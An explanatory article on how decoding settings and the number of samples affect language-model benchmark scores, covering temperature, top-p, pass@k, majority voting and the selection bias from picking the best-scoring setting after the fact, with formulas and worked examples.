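# Decoding settings chosen after the fact and inflated capability estimates

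## What decoding settings are and what it means to choose them after the fact

A language model takes some text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Decoding settings control the separate procedure that turns these probabilities into answers. People choose the temperature, the top-p cut-off, the number of answers per question and the rule for combining them. Changing any of these settings can raise or lower the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a way of marking the answers) without changing the model.

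Every score therefore depends on the decoding settings, and evaluators choose different ones. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared popular software packages for running GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question multiple-choice science test, and found default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) lists the settings behind published scores on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The developers of DeepSeek's distilled models used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and averaged over 64 answers per problem. OpenThinker's developers used temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and five answers per problem, while LIMO's used temperature 0 and a single answer. Such differences make scores hard to compare. Another problem arises when someone tries several settings and reports the best score.

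### From probabilities to an answer

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard procedure, which builds the answer one token at a time. Given the question, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding procedure converts the logits into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the text. The model then computes new logits for the longer text, and the process repeats until the model produces a stop marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

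The conversion uses a formula called the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Dividing by a small $T$ widens the gaps between logits, so the most likely token gets more of the probability. A large $T$ narrows the gaps and spreads the probability more evenly.

Suppose the text so far is "7 × 8 =" and only three tokens can come next: "56" with logit 2, "54" with logit 1 and "63" with logit 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "56" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. At temperature 0.5, the logits double to 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "56" rises to 86.7%. At temperature 2, the original logits halve to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 50.6%.

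Top-p then removes the unlikely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues proposed it because a real vocabulary has a tail of tens of thousands of improbable tokens which together carry enough probability to do damage: sooner or later the procedure draws an absurd one, and the model has to continue from there. The rule keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets the rest to zero and divides the survivors by their total so that they again add up to one. With $p$ = 0.9 and the temperature applied first, the example comes out like this:

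| Token | T = 0.5 | after top-p | T = 1 | after top-p | T = 2 | after top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 86.7% | 88.1% | 66.5% | 73.1% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| 54 | 11.7% | 11.9% | 24.5% | 26.9% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| 63 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 18.6% | 18.6% |

At temperatures 0.5 and 1, the top two tokens together reach 90%, so "63" drops out. At temperature 2 they reach only 81%, so all three tokens stay. The two settings interact, which is one reason evaluators often sweep them together.

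Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token instead of sampling. It is the limit of the formula as the temperature goes to zero, and most software labels it "temperature 0". In the example, it always gives 56. If the logits of "56" and "54" were swapped, the model would rank the right answer second. Greedy decoding would then always fail, while sampling at temperature 2 would succeed about 31% of the time. Low temperatures tend to help on questions where the most likely answer is right and hurt where it is wrong, so there is no reason to expect one temperature to be best on every benchmark.

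### What the scores count

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, and a run is one pass of the model over all the items. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the items. Evaluators often estimate it from many answers per item to reduce noise. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, also averaged over the items. Consensus@k is the score when the most common of k sampled answers counts as the model's answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method.

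Pass@1, pass@10 and consensus@10 can disagree sharply on the same set of answers. Say a model produces ten answers to one item, of which three are correct and five share the same mistake. The item scores about 30% under pass@1. It counts as solved under pass@10, because one correct answer is enough, and as failed under consensus@10, because the shared mistake is the most common answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one answer each, and 70.2% when one correct answer out of 100 was enough.

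### Real gain, selection bias and unequal tuning

When a score goes up after a change of settings, the model may really be doing better. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance on complex mathematics. If that is right, an evaluator who moves Gemini 3 from 0.2 to 1.0 will see a higher score, and a customer with new questions will see the same improvement. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that a mid-sized version of Codex did best on pass@1 at temperature 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8, since a higher temperature makes the hundred answers more varied and only one has to work. Looking for such settings is legitimate, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend it because a model run at a poor temperature has not had a fair test.

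A score can also look higher because someone kept the luckiest of several noisy results. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that difference was not statistically significant, and runs with identical settings varied over a similar range. If an evaluator had tried all of those configurations and published the 80%, its lead over the other scores would have been mostly luck, as far as anyone could tell from the data. Selection bias is how much the best-looking setting's measured score is expected to exceed its true score. It grows with the noise and with the number of settings tried. The problem is worse on small benchmarks such as AIME'24, where one extra correct answer raises a run's score by 3.3 percentage points.

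In practice, the published score usually includes both a real improvement from the chosen setting and some luck. A temperature of 0.8 might score four points above the default, with two points from real improvement and two from luck, but readers can't tell from the published score alone how much came from each.

Unequal tuning can make a comparison unfair even when both scores are accurate. If an evaluator searches for the best temperature for model A but leaves model B at a default that suits it badly, A's lead partly reflects the extra tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes the common case, in which practitioners measure their own model carefully and then compare the result with a leaderboard number that someone else obtained differently. The guide recommends running both models through the identical evaluation.

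In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) separated the effect of such tuning on comparisons between models from its effect on scores. They varied training settings such as the learning rate, so their figures do not transfer directly to decoding, but the problem has the same structure. On each of five image and language benchmarks, they trained eight kinds of model with 30 random configurations each, and repeated the procedure 30 times. When they picked one model's configuration on the reported items and its rivals' configurations on separate items, 18 of the 40 models changed rank. When they picked every model's configuration on the reported items, only 2 of the 40 did, and those two swaps were between models too close to tell apart. The scores were too high in both cases. A bias that all the models share may therefore do little harm to a ranking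 while still misleading readers about how good each model is. This depends on every model having had the same number of tries, which the experiment ensured but which is often impossible to check in a published table.

### What "after the fact" means

A choice of settings is after the fact if it depended on scores from the same items used for the reported result, even if it was made before the final run. For example, an evaluator might do a single final run at temperature 0.7 because 0.7 scored best in an earlier test on the same questions. The label does not apply if she runs four temperatures and reports all four, or reports only the one she named beforehand.

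Suppose a team tests one model at four temperatures on three benchmarks of 100 items each, and temperature makes no real difference to the model's performance. On new questions of the same kinds, the model would score 60% in mathematics, 40% in science and 70% in coding at every setting. The scores from the team's runs vary around those values.

| Benchmark | T = 0.2 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.8 | T = 1.0 | Best cell | True score |
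|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 58 | 63 | 60 | 57 | 63 | 60 |
| Science | 41 | 37 | 40 | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| Coding | 72 | 69 | 74 | 67 | 74 | 70 |
| Average | 57.0 | 56.3 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 60.3 | 56.7 |

The team publishes the "best cell" column, reasoning sensibly that different tasks call for different temperatures. The model did obtain every score in the column, but the published average is 3.7 points above the true one and higher than the average at any single temperature in the team's own runs. Had the team picked one temperature for all three benchmarks, it would have chosen 0.8 and reported 58.0. That is still too high, but by much less, because lucky scores on the different benchmarks would then have to occur at the same temperature.

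Chen and colleagues published results of this type and said so. To compare Codex with two outside models, they ran GPT-Neo at temperatures 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and GPT-J at 0.2 and 0.8, and took the best result in each case. They used the same 164 problems to choose the temperature and to calculate the score.

An evaluator can avoid the dependence by tuning on held-out items, which play no part in the reported score, or by adopting settings that someone else fixed in advance. *AIDABench* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, used each provider's recommended temperature, such as 0.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, to keep out "ad-hoc decoding choices". This takes the choice away from the evaluator, but some bias may remain, since a provider could have based its recommendation on scores from well-known public benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning the settings separately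 for each model and then holding them fixed across tasks. That rules out the best-cell column above, but a smaller bias remains if the tuning used the reported items.

### Who sets the controls and who relies on the scores

Customers can no longer choose the temperature or top-p for many leading commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove both parameters from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none", an option GPT-6 Astra lacks. Google ignores both parameters from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards and plans to return an error in future models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026) release notes list an error for any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Outside evaluators of these models cannot pick the temperature that happens to give the best score or check how a different one would have changed the results, but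 they can still choose how many answers to draw and how to combine them. With models whose weights are public, they can choose every setting.

Vendors use the resulting scores to sell models. Google's migration guide recommends Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to users of Gemini 2.5 Flash partly because it scores 18.0% on HLE, a test of reasoning, compared with 11.0% for 2.5 Flash. Buyers want to know how well a model will do on their own questions, and a score from settings chosen after the fact tends to overstate this. Researchers also use published scores to decide which training methods to build on, and Hochlehnert and colleagues warn that unreliable evaluations can "misguide adoption" and skew later research.

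Judgements of capability also affect decisions about release. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, it said that it would keep the release of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, limited and test new cybersecurity safeguards on less capable models first. If a score is inflated, a developer can end up holding back a model that is no more dangerous than its predecessor. A badly chosen setting can also make a dangerous model look safe.

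## How picking the best-scoring setting biases a score

The number of settings tried, K, and the noise in each measurement are enough to calculate how much luck to expect in a published best score.

Suppose a model does equally well at every temperature on a 30-item test. It always solves 12 items, never solves another nine, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining nine. Its true score, the average over infinitely many runs, is 16.5 out of 30, or 55%. The nine uncertain items behave like coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 1.5 items, so a single run typically scores about 5 percentage points away from 55%. An evaluator runs the test once at each of ten temperatures and publishes the highest score.

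### The expected maximum

Write the measured score of setting $k$ as

$$X_k = \mu + s Z_k$$

where $\mu$ is the true score, $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $Z_k$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). All the settings have the same $\mu$ and $s$, so the setting with the largest $Z_k$ wins. Averaged over many repetitions of the whole exercise, the winner's score exceeds the truth by

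$$E[\max_k X_k] - \mu = s\,\kappa_K, \qquad \kappa_K = E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)]$$

With one setting, $\kappa_1$ is zero and there is no bias. With two settings, we can use the fact that the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ is zero in expectation. Their difference is normal with standard deviation √2, so its expected absolute value is 2/√π, or 1.13, and $\kappa_2$ is half of that, or 0.56. Each measurement is right on average, so the bias comes entirely from keeping the higher one.

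For more settings, $\kappa_K$ comes from an integral:

$$\kappa_K = \int z \, K \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{K-1}\, dz$$

Here $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw falls below $z$. The integrand accounts for the K ways one draw can land at $z$ while the others fall below it.

| Settings tried (K) | κ | Bias with one run each (s = 5) | Bias with 16 runs each (s = 1.25) |
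|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 3.1 |

With ten temperatures and one run each, the evaluator should expect to publish a score of about 62.7% for a model whose true score is 55%, a bias of 7.7 points. The bell curve is a good approximation here, since the exact coin-toss probabilities give a bias of 7.5 points. If she runs each temperature 16 times and compares the averages, the noise falls to 5/√16, or 1.25 points, and the bias falls to 1.9 points.

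Most of the bias comes from the first few settings. In the single-run case, going from one setting to ten adds 7.7 points, and going to 100 adds only another 4.8. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, derive an upper limit that also covers non-normal noise, provided its tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. For independent noise, the limit is s√(2 ln K). With ten settings that is 2.15s, compared with an exact value of 1.54s for normal noise, so the limit is too high to use as an estimate.

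Longer tests also reduce the bias, but slowly. De la Pena and colleagues show that the bias in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *SOTA or Luck?* for leaderboards, which compare models instead of settings. On a leaderboard, halving the winner's expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks. A 120-item test with the same mix of items as the 30-item one would still have a bias of 3.8 points after one run at each of ten temperatures.

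### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have the same problem when they rank projects by estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the alternative with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. They define disappointment as the chosen alternative's estimate minus its true value, which is the same quantity as selection bias. With three equally good alternatives and noise of one unit, the expected disappointment is 0.85, which is $\kappa_3$.

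Disappointment shrinks when some alternatives really are better than others, because luck then less often determines which one is picked. It shrinks more slowly than the 2006 article indicated, however, because the article's simulation contained an error. Smith and Winkler (2007) published new figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. When the three true values lie one noise standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. When they lie two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05, even though the best alternative is picked 92% of the time.

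The faulty figures nearly match a different quantity, the winning estimate minus the true value of the *best* alternative, which may not be the one that won. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), which is about business experiments, distinguishes this overstatement from the winning estimate minus the winner's own true value. The two differ by the regret, which is the loss from picking something other than the best option. In a temperature sweep, a customer who plans to use the published temperature needs to know how far the score overstates the model's performance at that temperature. Someone who wants to know how well the model could do at its best temperature needs to compare the score with that higher value, and will find less overstatement.

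The overstatement is largest when all the settings have equal true scores. The winner's error can never exceed the largest of the K errors, and it always equals the largest only if the true scores tie. In practice, a near-tie is almost as bad. Xu and colleagues give an example of two models with true scores of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The winner's score is 1.25 points too high on average, compared with 1.26 points for an exact tie, and the weaker model won 43% of the time in their simulation. With a true gap of 10 points, the average overstatement drops to 0.008 points.

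### Splitting a lead into real gain and overstatement

Decoding settings usually differ somewhat in quality. Suppose their true scores have standard deviation $t$, and measurement adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$. The measured scores then have standard deviation $\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$, and the highest one exceeds the average by $\kappa_K\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$.

Only part of that lead will survive on a repeat. If both distributions are normal, the expected true lead is a fixed fraction of the measured one, $t^2/(t^2+s^2)$, which is the share of the variance that comes from real differences. This is regression to the mean, the same effect that makes the children of very tall parents a little shorter than their parents on average. Multiplying the lead by this fraction, and by what remains, gives

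$$\text{real gain} = \frac{t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}\,\kappa_K, \qquad \text{overstatement} = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}\,\kappa_K$$

For ten settings, in percentage points:

| True differences (t) | Noise (s) | Measured lead | Real gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7.7 | 0 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.8 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The measured leads in the first three rows are similar, but the real gains range from zero to 3.3 points, so a reader would need an estimate of the noise to tell the cases apart. The last row repeats the third with 16 runs per setting. The overstatement almost disappears, which lowers the published score. The real gain rises because the evaluator picks a good setting more reliably, so the model will do better on the next run.

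Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same split for systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round the model proposes K rewrites, scores them on a small set of items and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction (the incumbent). Their Proposition 1 puts the average overstatement of the best rewrite's gain at

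$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K + E[c]$$

where $\sigma^2$ corresponds to $t^2+s^2$ and $h^2$ to $t^2/(t^2+s^2)$, so that the first term equals the overstatement formula above. The second term, $c$, is an error common to all the rewrites, which compete with the same incumbent on the same items. It raises or lowers all of them together, so it has no effect on which one wins, and it averages zero on fresh items.

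Hu and Tang tested the formula on instructions rewritten by Qwen models. They repeatedly split a pool of 600 items in two, picked the best rewrite on one part and scored it again on the other. Across nine configurations, with 8 to 256 items used for selection, the predicted fraction of the winner's lead that was real differed from the observed fraction by 0.064 on average. With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the measured lead was real. The formula also applies to decoding settings, but these percentages may not hold there, because rewritten instructions may differ from one another more than neighbouring temperatures do.

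Even a single alternative setting can bias a score if the evaluator switches to it only when it scores higher. Hu and Tang work out a case in which the alternative is truly worse by one standard deviation of the noise, so it looks better only 16% of the time. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the measured difference on those occasions is 7.6 points too high on average. The evaluator would then report an average gain of 2.6 points from a change that lowers the model's true score by 5.

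### Settings that face the same items

The bias in the coin-toss example was an excess over what the model would average on the same 30 items. A buyer cares about new questions, and for her there is a second source of noise, because whoever wrote the test might have come up with 30 easier or harder items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between repeated answers prediction noise and the variation from the choice of items data noise. The two variances add up. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of an average score over $n$ items, with $m$ answers to each, as

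$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{items}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{m}\right)$$

$V_{\text{items}}$ measures how much the model's chance of success differs from item to item, and $V_{\text{answers}}$ measures how much single answers vary around that chance. More runs shrink only $V_{\text{answers}}$. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $V_{\text{items}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{answers}}$ is 1/6. Two runs then cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two thirds.

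On the coin-toss test, the choice of questions contributes a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Combining this with the 5 points from a single run gives a total standard deviation of 9.1 points. If the errors of the ten temperatures were independent, the best score would overstate performance on new questions by 14 points.

They are not independent, because all ten temperatures face the same items. An easy set of questions lifts every score, and what lifts every score cannot decide the winner. If the errors of any two settings have correlation $r$, each measured score splits into a common part $C$ and a part of its own:

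$$X_k = \mu + s\left(\sqrt{r}\,C + \sqrt{1-r}\,Z_k\right)$$

The common part averages zero whichever setting wins, so the bias becomes $s\sqrt{1-r}\,\kappa_K$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it.

In the example, suppose temperature now raises the model's chance of answering correctly on some items and lowers it on others, without changing its average over all possible questions. Suppose also that the item-related errors at any two temperatures correlate at 0.95. The coin-toss errors are uncorrelated because the model answers afresh each time. The overall correlation is then 0.66, and the bias falls from 14 points to 8.1. It falls to 3.2 with 16 runs per temperature and to 2.6 with unlimited runs.

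Those last 2.6 points come from how well a temperature suits these particular items. Low temperatures do well on items where the model's most likely answer is right, so if the 30 items happen to include a larger share of those than the wider population of questions, a low temperature will score best. A thousand runs would confirm that it is best on these 30 items, but not that it is best on other questions. Only using more items, or new ones, reduces this part of the bias.

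For two equally good competitors, the bias is 0.4 times the standard error of the difference between their scores. Testing both on the same problems can reduce that error, as in Wang's figures for HumanEval, the 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex. For two models that each solve about half the problems, Wang puts the standard error at 6 points if one ignores that the problems are the same, which gives a bias of 2.4 points. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces the standard error to 4 points and the bias to 1.6. Averaging over many answers as well reduces the standard error to 1 or 2 points and the bias to between 0.4 and 0.8. Two temperatures of one model probably agree on which problems are hard at least as much as two different models do, so their bias should be no larger.

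Temperature also changes the balance between data noise and prediction noise. In Miller's example of a true/false test, greedy decoding makes the model always right on questions it would otherwise get right more than half the time, and always wrong on those it would get right less than half the time. Repeated runs then agree perfectly, but $V_{\text{items}}$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where data noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. A score that is identical on every run at temperature 0 can therefore be just as uncertain an estimate of performance on new questions as one that varies between runs at 0.8, and extra runs won't reduce that uncertainty.

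### One setting per benchmark or one for all

Developers usually publish scores on several benchmarks. Suppose there are nine, each with 5 points of independent noise, and none of the ten settings is really better than another. An evaluator who picks the best-scoring setting for each benchmark inflates each score by 7.7 points on average, so the mean across benchmarks is inflated by the same amount. Averaging normally reduces noise because positive and negative errors cancel, but the errors selected this way are nearly all positive.

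If she instead picks the one setting with the highest average across the nine benchmarks, the bias falls to 2.6 points, because averaging reduces the noise to 5/√9, or 1.67 points. Both methods use the same 90 measurements, but choosing a setting separately for each benchmark amounts to choosing among a billion combinations (ten settings for each of nine benchmarks) instead of ten. In general, separate selection multiplies the bias by the square root of the number of benchmarks, compared with choosing one setting for all of them.

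The usual argument for separate selection is that different tasks need different settings. Whether this justifies separate selection depends on how the real differences are spread. The table shows the effect on the average score when the true differences and the noise on each benchmark are both 3 points, again with ten settings and nine benchmarks.

| | Best setting for each benchmark | One setting for all |
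|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark favours different settings | real gain 3.3, overstatement 3.3 | real gain 1.1, overstatement 1.1 |
| All benchmarks favour the same settings | real gain 3.3, overstatement 3.3 | real gain 4.4, overstatement 0.5 |

In the first row, separate selection finds settings that are truly better, and a customer who can tune for her own task will share in the improvement. It also raises the published average by an equal amount through luck. In the second row, separate selection picks worse settings and reports a more inflated score, because the evaluator ignores the results for each setting on the other eight benchmarks. The separate-selection scores look the same in both rows, so they aren't evidence that the tasks needed different settings. The evaluator would have to show that the best-scoring setting on each benchmark also wins on new items from that benchmark.

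### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume equally noisy measurements, which a temperature sweep tends to violate. Greedy decoding gives almost the same score on every run, while scores at a high temperature vary more. Suppose one greedy setting and nine noisy ones all have a true score of 60% on the items in the test. The greedy setting scores highest only if all nine others fall below 60%, which happens about once in 512 sweeps. A sweep that runs each setting once therefore favours high temperatures simply because their scores vary more. Running some settings more often than others similarly favours those with fewer runs.

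The real differences between settings may also be lopsided. If nine temperatures are equally good and the tenth produces gibberish and scores 30 points lower, the standard deviation of the true scores is 9 points. With 5 points of noise, the formula then predicts an overstatement of 3.7 points. The actual overstatement is 7.4 points, because only noise separates the nine good temperatures. Hu and Tang had this problem with their rewrites, a few of which did very badly. When they replaced the bell curve with the actual distribution of effects, the average error of their prediction fell from 0.064 to 0.034.

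The normal approximation is less accurate for small tests and for scores near 100%. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, reports that standard confidence intervals based on the normal distribution contain the true score less often than they should. For selection bias, the approximation is least accurate near 100%. For example, a model that always solves 29 of 30 items and has an even chance of solving the last one has a true score of 98.3%. The formula gives a bias of 2.6 points for ten settings, but the score cannot exceed 100%, so the actual bias is 1.7 points.

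Counting the settings can be difficult too. K includes every configuration that could have ended up in the published table, even quick trials that nobody wrote down. Near-duplicate settings add less to the bias than distinct ones. At a low temperature, top-p values of 0.95 and 1.0 leave the probabilities almost unchanged, and if the software reuses the same random numbers, the two settings will produce nearly identical answers. Their errors are then highly correlated, so together they add little more than one setting would.

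Evaluators often tune in stages, for example by sweeping the temperature first and then sweeping top-p at the winning temperature on the same items. The formula describes only the first stage. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 selection items, changes accepted in the first round overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, against a prediction of 9.0. When the incumbent was itself an earlier winner, new changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points against a prediction of 9.7, probably because the incumbent's own lucky score made it harder to beat. The errors still accumulated. In a preregistered study by Hu and Tang, systems that kept reusing the same 16 items finished with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on held-out items, compared with 1 to 5 points when the reused set had 256 items.

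Finally, the calculation assumes that each measurement is right on average before anyone selects. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, point out that this holds for simple averages over a fixed list of options, which is what a sweep of decoding settings produces. Choosing on one part of the data and scoring on another then removes the bias, but it does not when the measurements are already biased before selection. Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no method could beat random assignment. Evaluations that relied on a predictive model still found employment gains of around 60%, and the paper shows that using separate data for choosing and evaluating does not fix the problem. A benchmark would have a similar problem if its automatic marker wrongly gave credit for a style of answer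 more common at one temperature. That temperature would win on both the tuning items and the held-out ones, because the same marking error would affect both.

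## How the number of samples changes what a score measures

The selection-bias formulas assume that every setting in a sweep estimates the same quantity, such as the chance that a single answer is right. This assumption fails when the settings differ in how many answers per question count towards the score. A model can score 10% when it gives one answer per question and 45% when it gives ten and only one has to be right, and both figures can be exact.

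### Estimating pass@k

If a model answers an item correctly with probability $p$, then $k$ independent answers are all wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$. For that item,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all items. Nobody knows $p$, so evaluators draw $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. The standard estimator comes from Chen and colleagues:

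$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. Suppose two of ten answers are correct and $k$ is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five answers from ten, and 56 of them use only the eight wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. The estimate is right on average because any five of the ten answers are five independent tries, and the formula averages over every such set.

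Putting the observed success rate into the first formula gives an estimate that is too low on average, as Chen and colleagues showed. With a rate of 2/10, the estimate is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.672. This is the chance of getting at least one correct answer when drawing five times from the pool of ten and putting each answer back, so the same wrong answer can come up twice.

If $p$ is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.672, and the shortcut is exactly right when two of the ten answers are correct. But the number of correct answers varies from batch to batch. A batch with none lowers the shortcut's estimate by 0.67, while a batch with four raises it by only 0.25. The shortcut's average over many batches is 0.594. With 50 answers per item it is 0.656, so an evaluator who uses the shortcut can add six points to a score by drawing more answers. With the unbiased estimator, drawing more answers only reduces the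 noise. Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers per problem to estimate pass@k for $k$ up to 100.

The $n$ answers also have to be separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when someone instead sets $n$ to the number of unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) and $c$ to the number that one program passes. A program that passes four of ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes two of five gets 1.000, although both programs are faulty. On simulated results for three invented coding agents, the average score was 0.966 with this mistake and 0.042 with attempts counted correctly. Jiang and colleagues attribute the error to coding benchmarks in general, but the implementation they test is their own, so the paper is better evidence of how much the error can inflate scores than of how common it is.

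### What a larger k measures

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success on half the items and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is 44.6%. The table compares it with two other imaginary models.

| Chance of success | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on half the items, 0 on the rest | 10% | 44.6% | 50.0% |
| 10% on every item | 10% | 65.1% | 100.0% |
| 100% on 12% of the items, 0 on the rest | 12% | 12% | 12% |

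The last model is the best of the three on pass@1 and the worst on pass@10. These numbers contain no noise, so more testing would not reconcile the two rankings. As $k$ grows, pass@k approaches the share of items that the model has any chance of getting right, however small.

The first two models have the same pass@1 but very different pass@10, so pass@10 can't be calculated from the benchmark's average pass@1 alone. Putting 10% into the formula gives 65.1% for both. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that this calculation overestimates pass@k if the chance of success varies between items. The safe procedure, which Milletarì and Kundu (2026) set out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, is to estimate pass@k for each item and then average the estimates.

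Whether training seems to have worked can depend on the choice of $k$. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 simulated office and customer-service tasks that Li, Ko and colleagues introduced in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026). Training raised pass@1 by between 3.9 and 14.5 points in each of the five business areas. At $k$ = 5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at $k$ = 20 the two versions scored almost the same. The model probably became better at tasks it could already do some of the time and learned to do few new ones. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* that the instruction-trained version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite clearly beat the base version on pass@1, but the base version overtook it as $k$ grew,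 probably because its answers were more varied. The same happened with many, but not all, of the other models they tested.

Some researchers therefore treat pass@k as the better measure of a model's capability. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses scores up to pass@8, all at temperature 0.6, to judge whether a training method has expanded a model's reasoning. This is risky when only a short final answer is graded, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning or luck. On a test with four options per question, random guessing gets 25% on pass@1 and 90% on pass@8. Guessing is much less of a problem with code, which rarely passes a good set of tests by accident.

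### When one success is enough

A user can get the performance that pass@k measures only if they can find the correct answer among the $k$. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k scores a model as if an oracle that already knows the tests picked the best answer. They tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, and it solved 37.7% of the problems with one answer each. With 100 answers, and the benchmark's own unit tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the answer whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average, it solved 44.5%. A programmer who has written the tests in advance can get the whole 40-point gain, but someone who wants a single autocomplete suggestion can get only about seven points of it.

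Even an incomplete checker can be enough to pick out a correct program from many samples. Programming-contest problems usually come with a few worked examples, and Chen and colleagues used three per problem to filter 1,000 programs from Codex. On introductory problems, 22.8% of programs that passed the filter were fully correct, compared with 4.1% of unfiltered programs. Counting a problem as solved if any of the 1,000 programs was correct gave 25.0%, so the filter recovered nearly all of the possible gain. On the harder interview problems, the score was 2.6% with the filter and 3.7% when any correct program counted.

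A checker does not help if failed attempts do harm. Li and colleagues restore the company's database before every attempt on Thinkingbox, but a real company can't let an agent issue four wrong refunds before the right one. *τ-bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark of customer-service tasks, recommends pass@k for work such as coding, where tests can confirm a solution, and a stricter measure for work that needs consistency. Pass@k is also relevant to hacking, where the attacker can see which attempt got in, so the number of attempts matters in tests of dangerous capabilities.

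### Majority voting

A customer can draw $k$ answers and take the most common one without needing a way to check which are correct. Consensus@k therefore measures performance the customer can actually get, at $k$ times the cost of a single answer. Whether voting beats a single answer depends on what mistakes the model makes.

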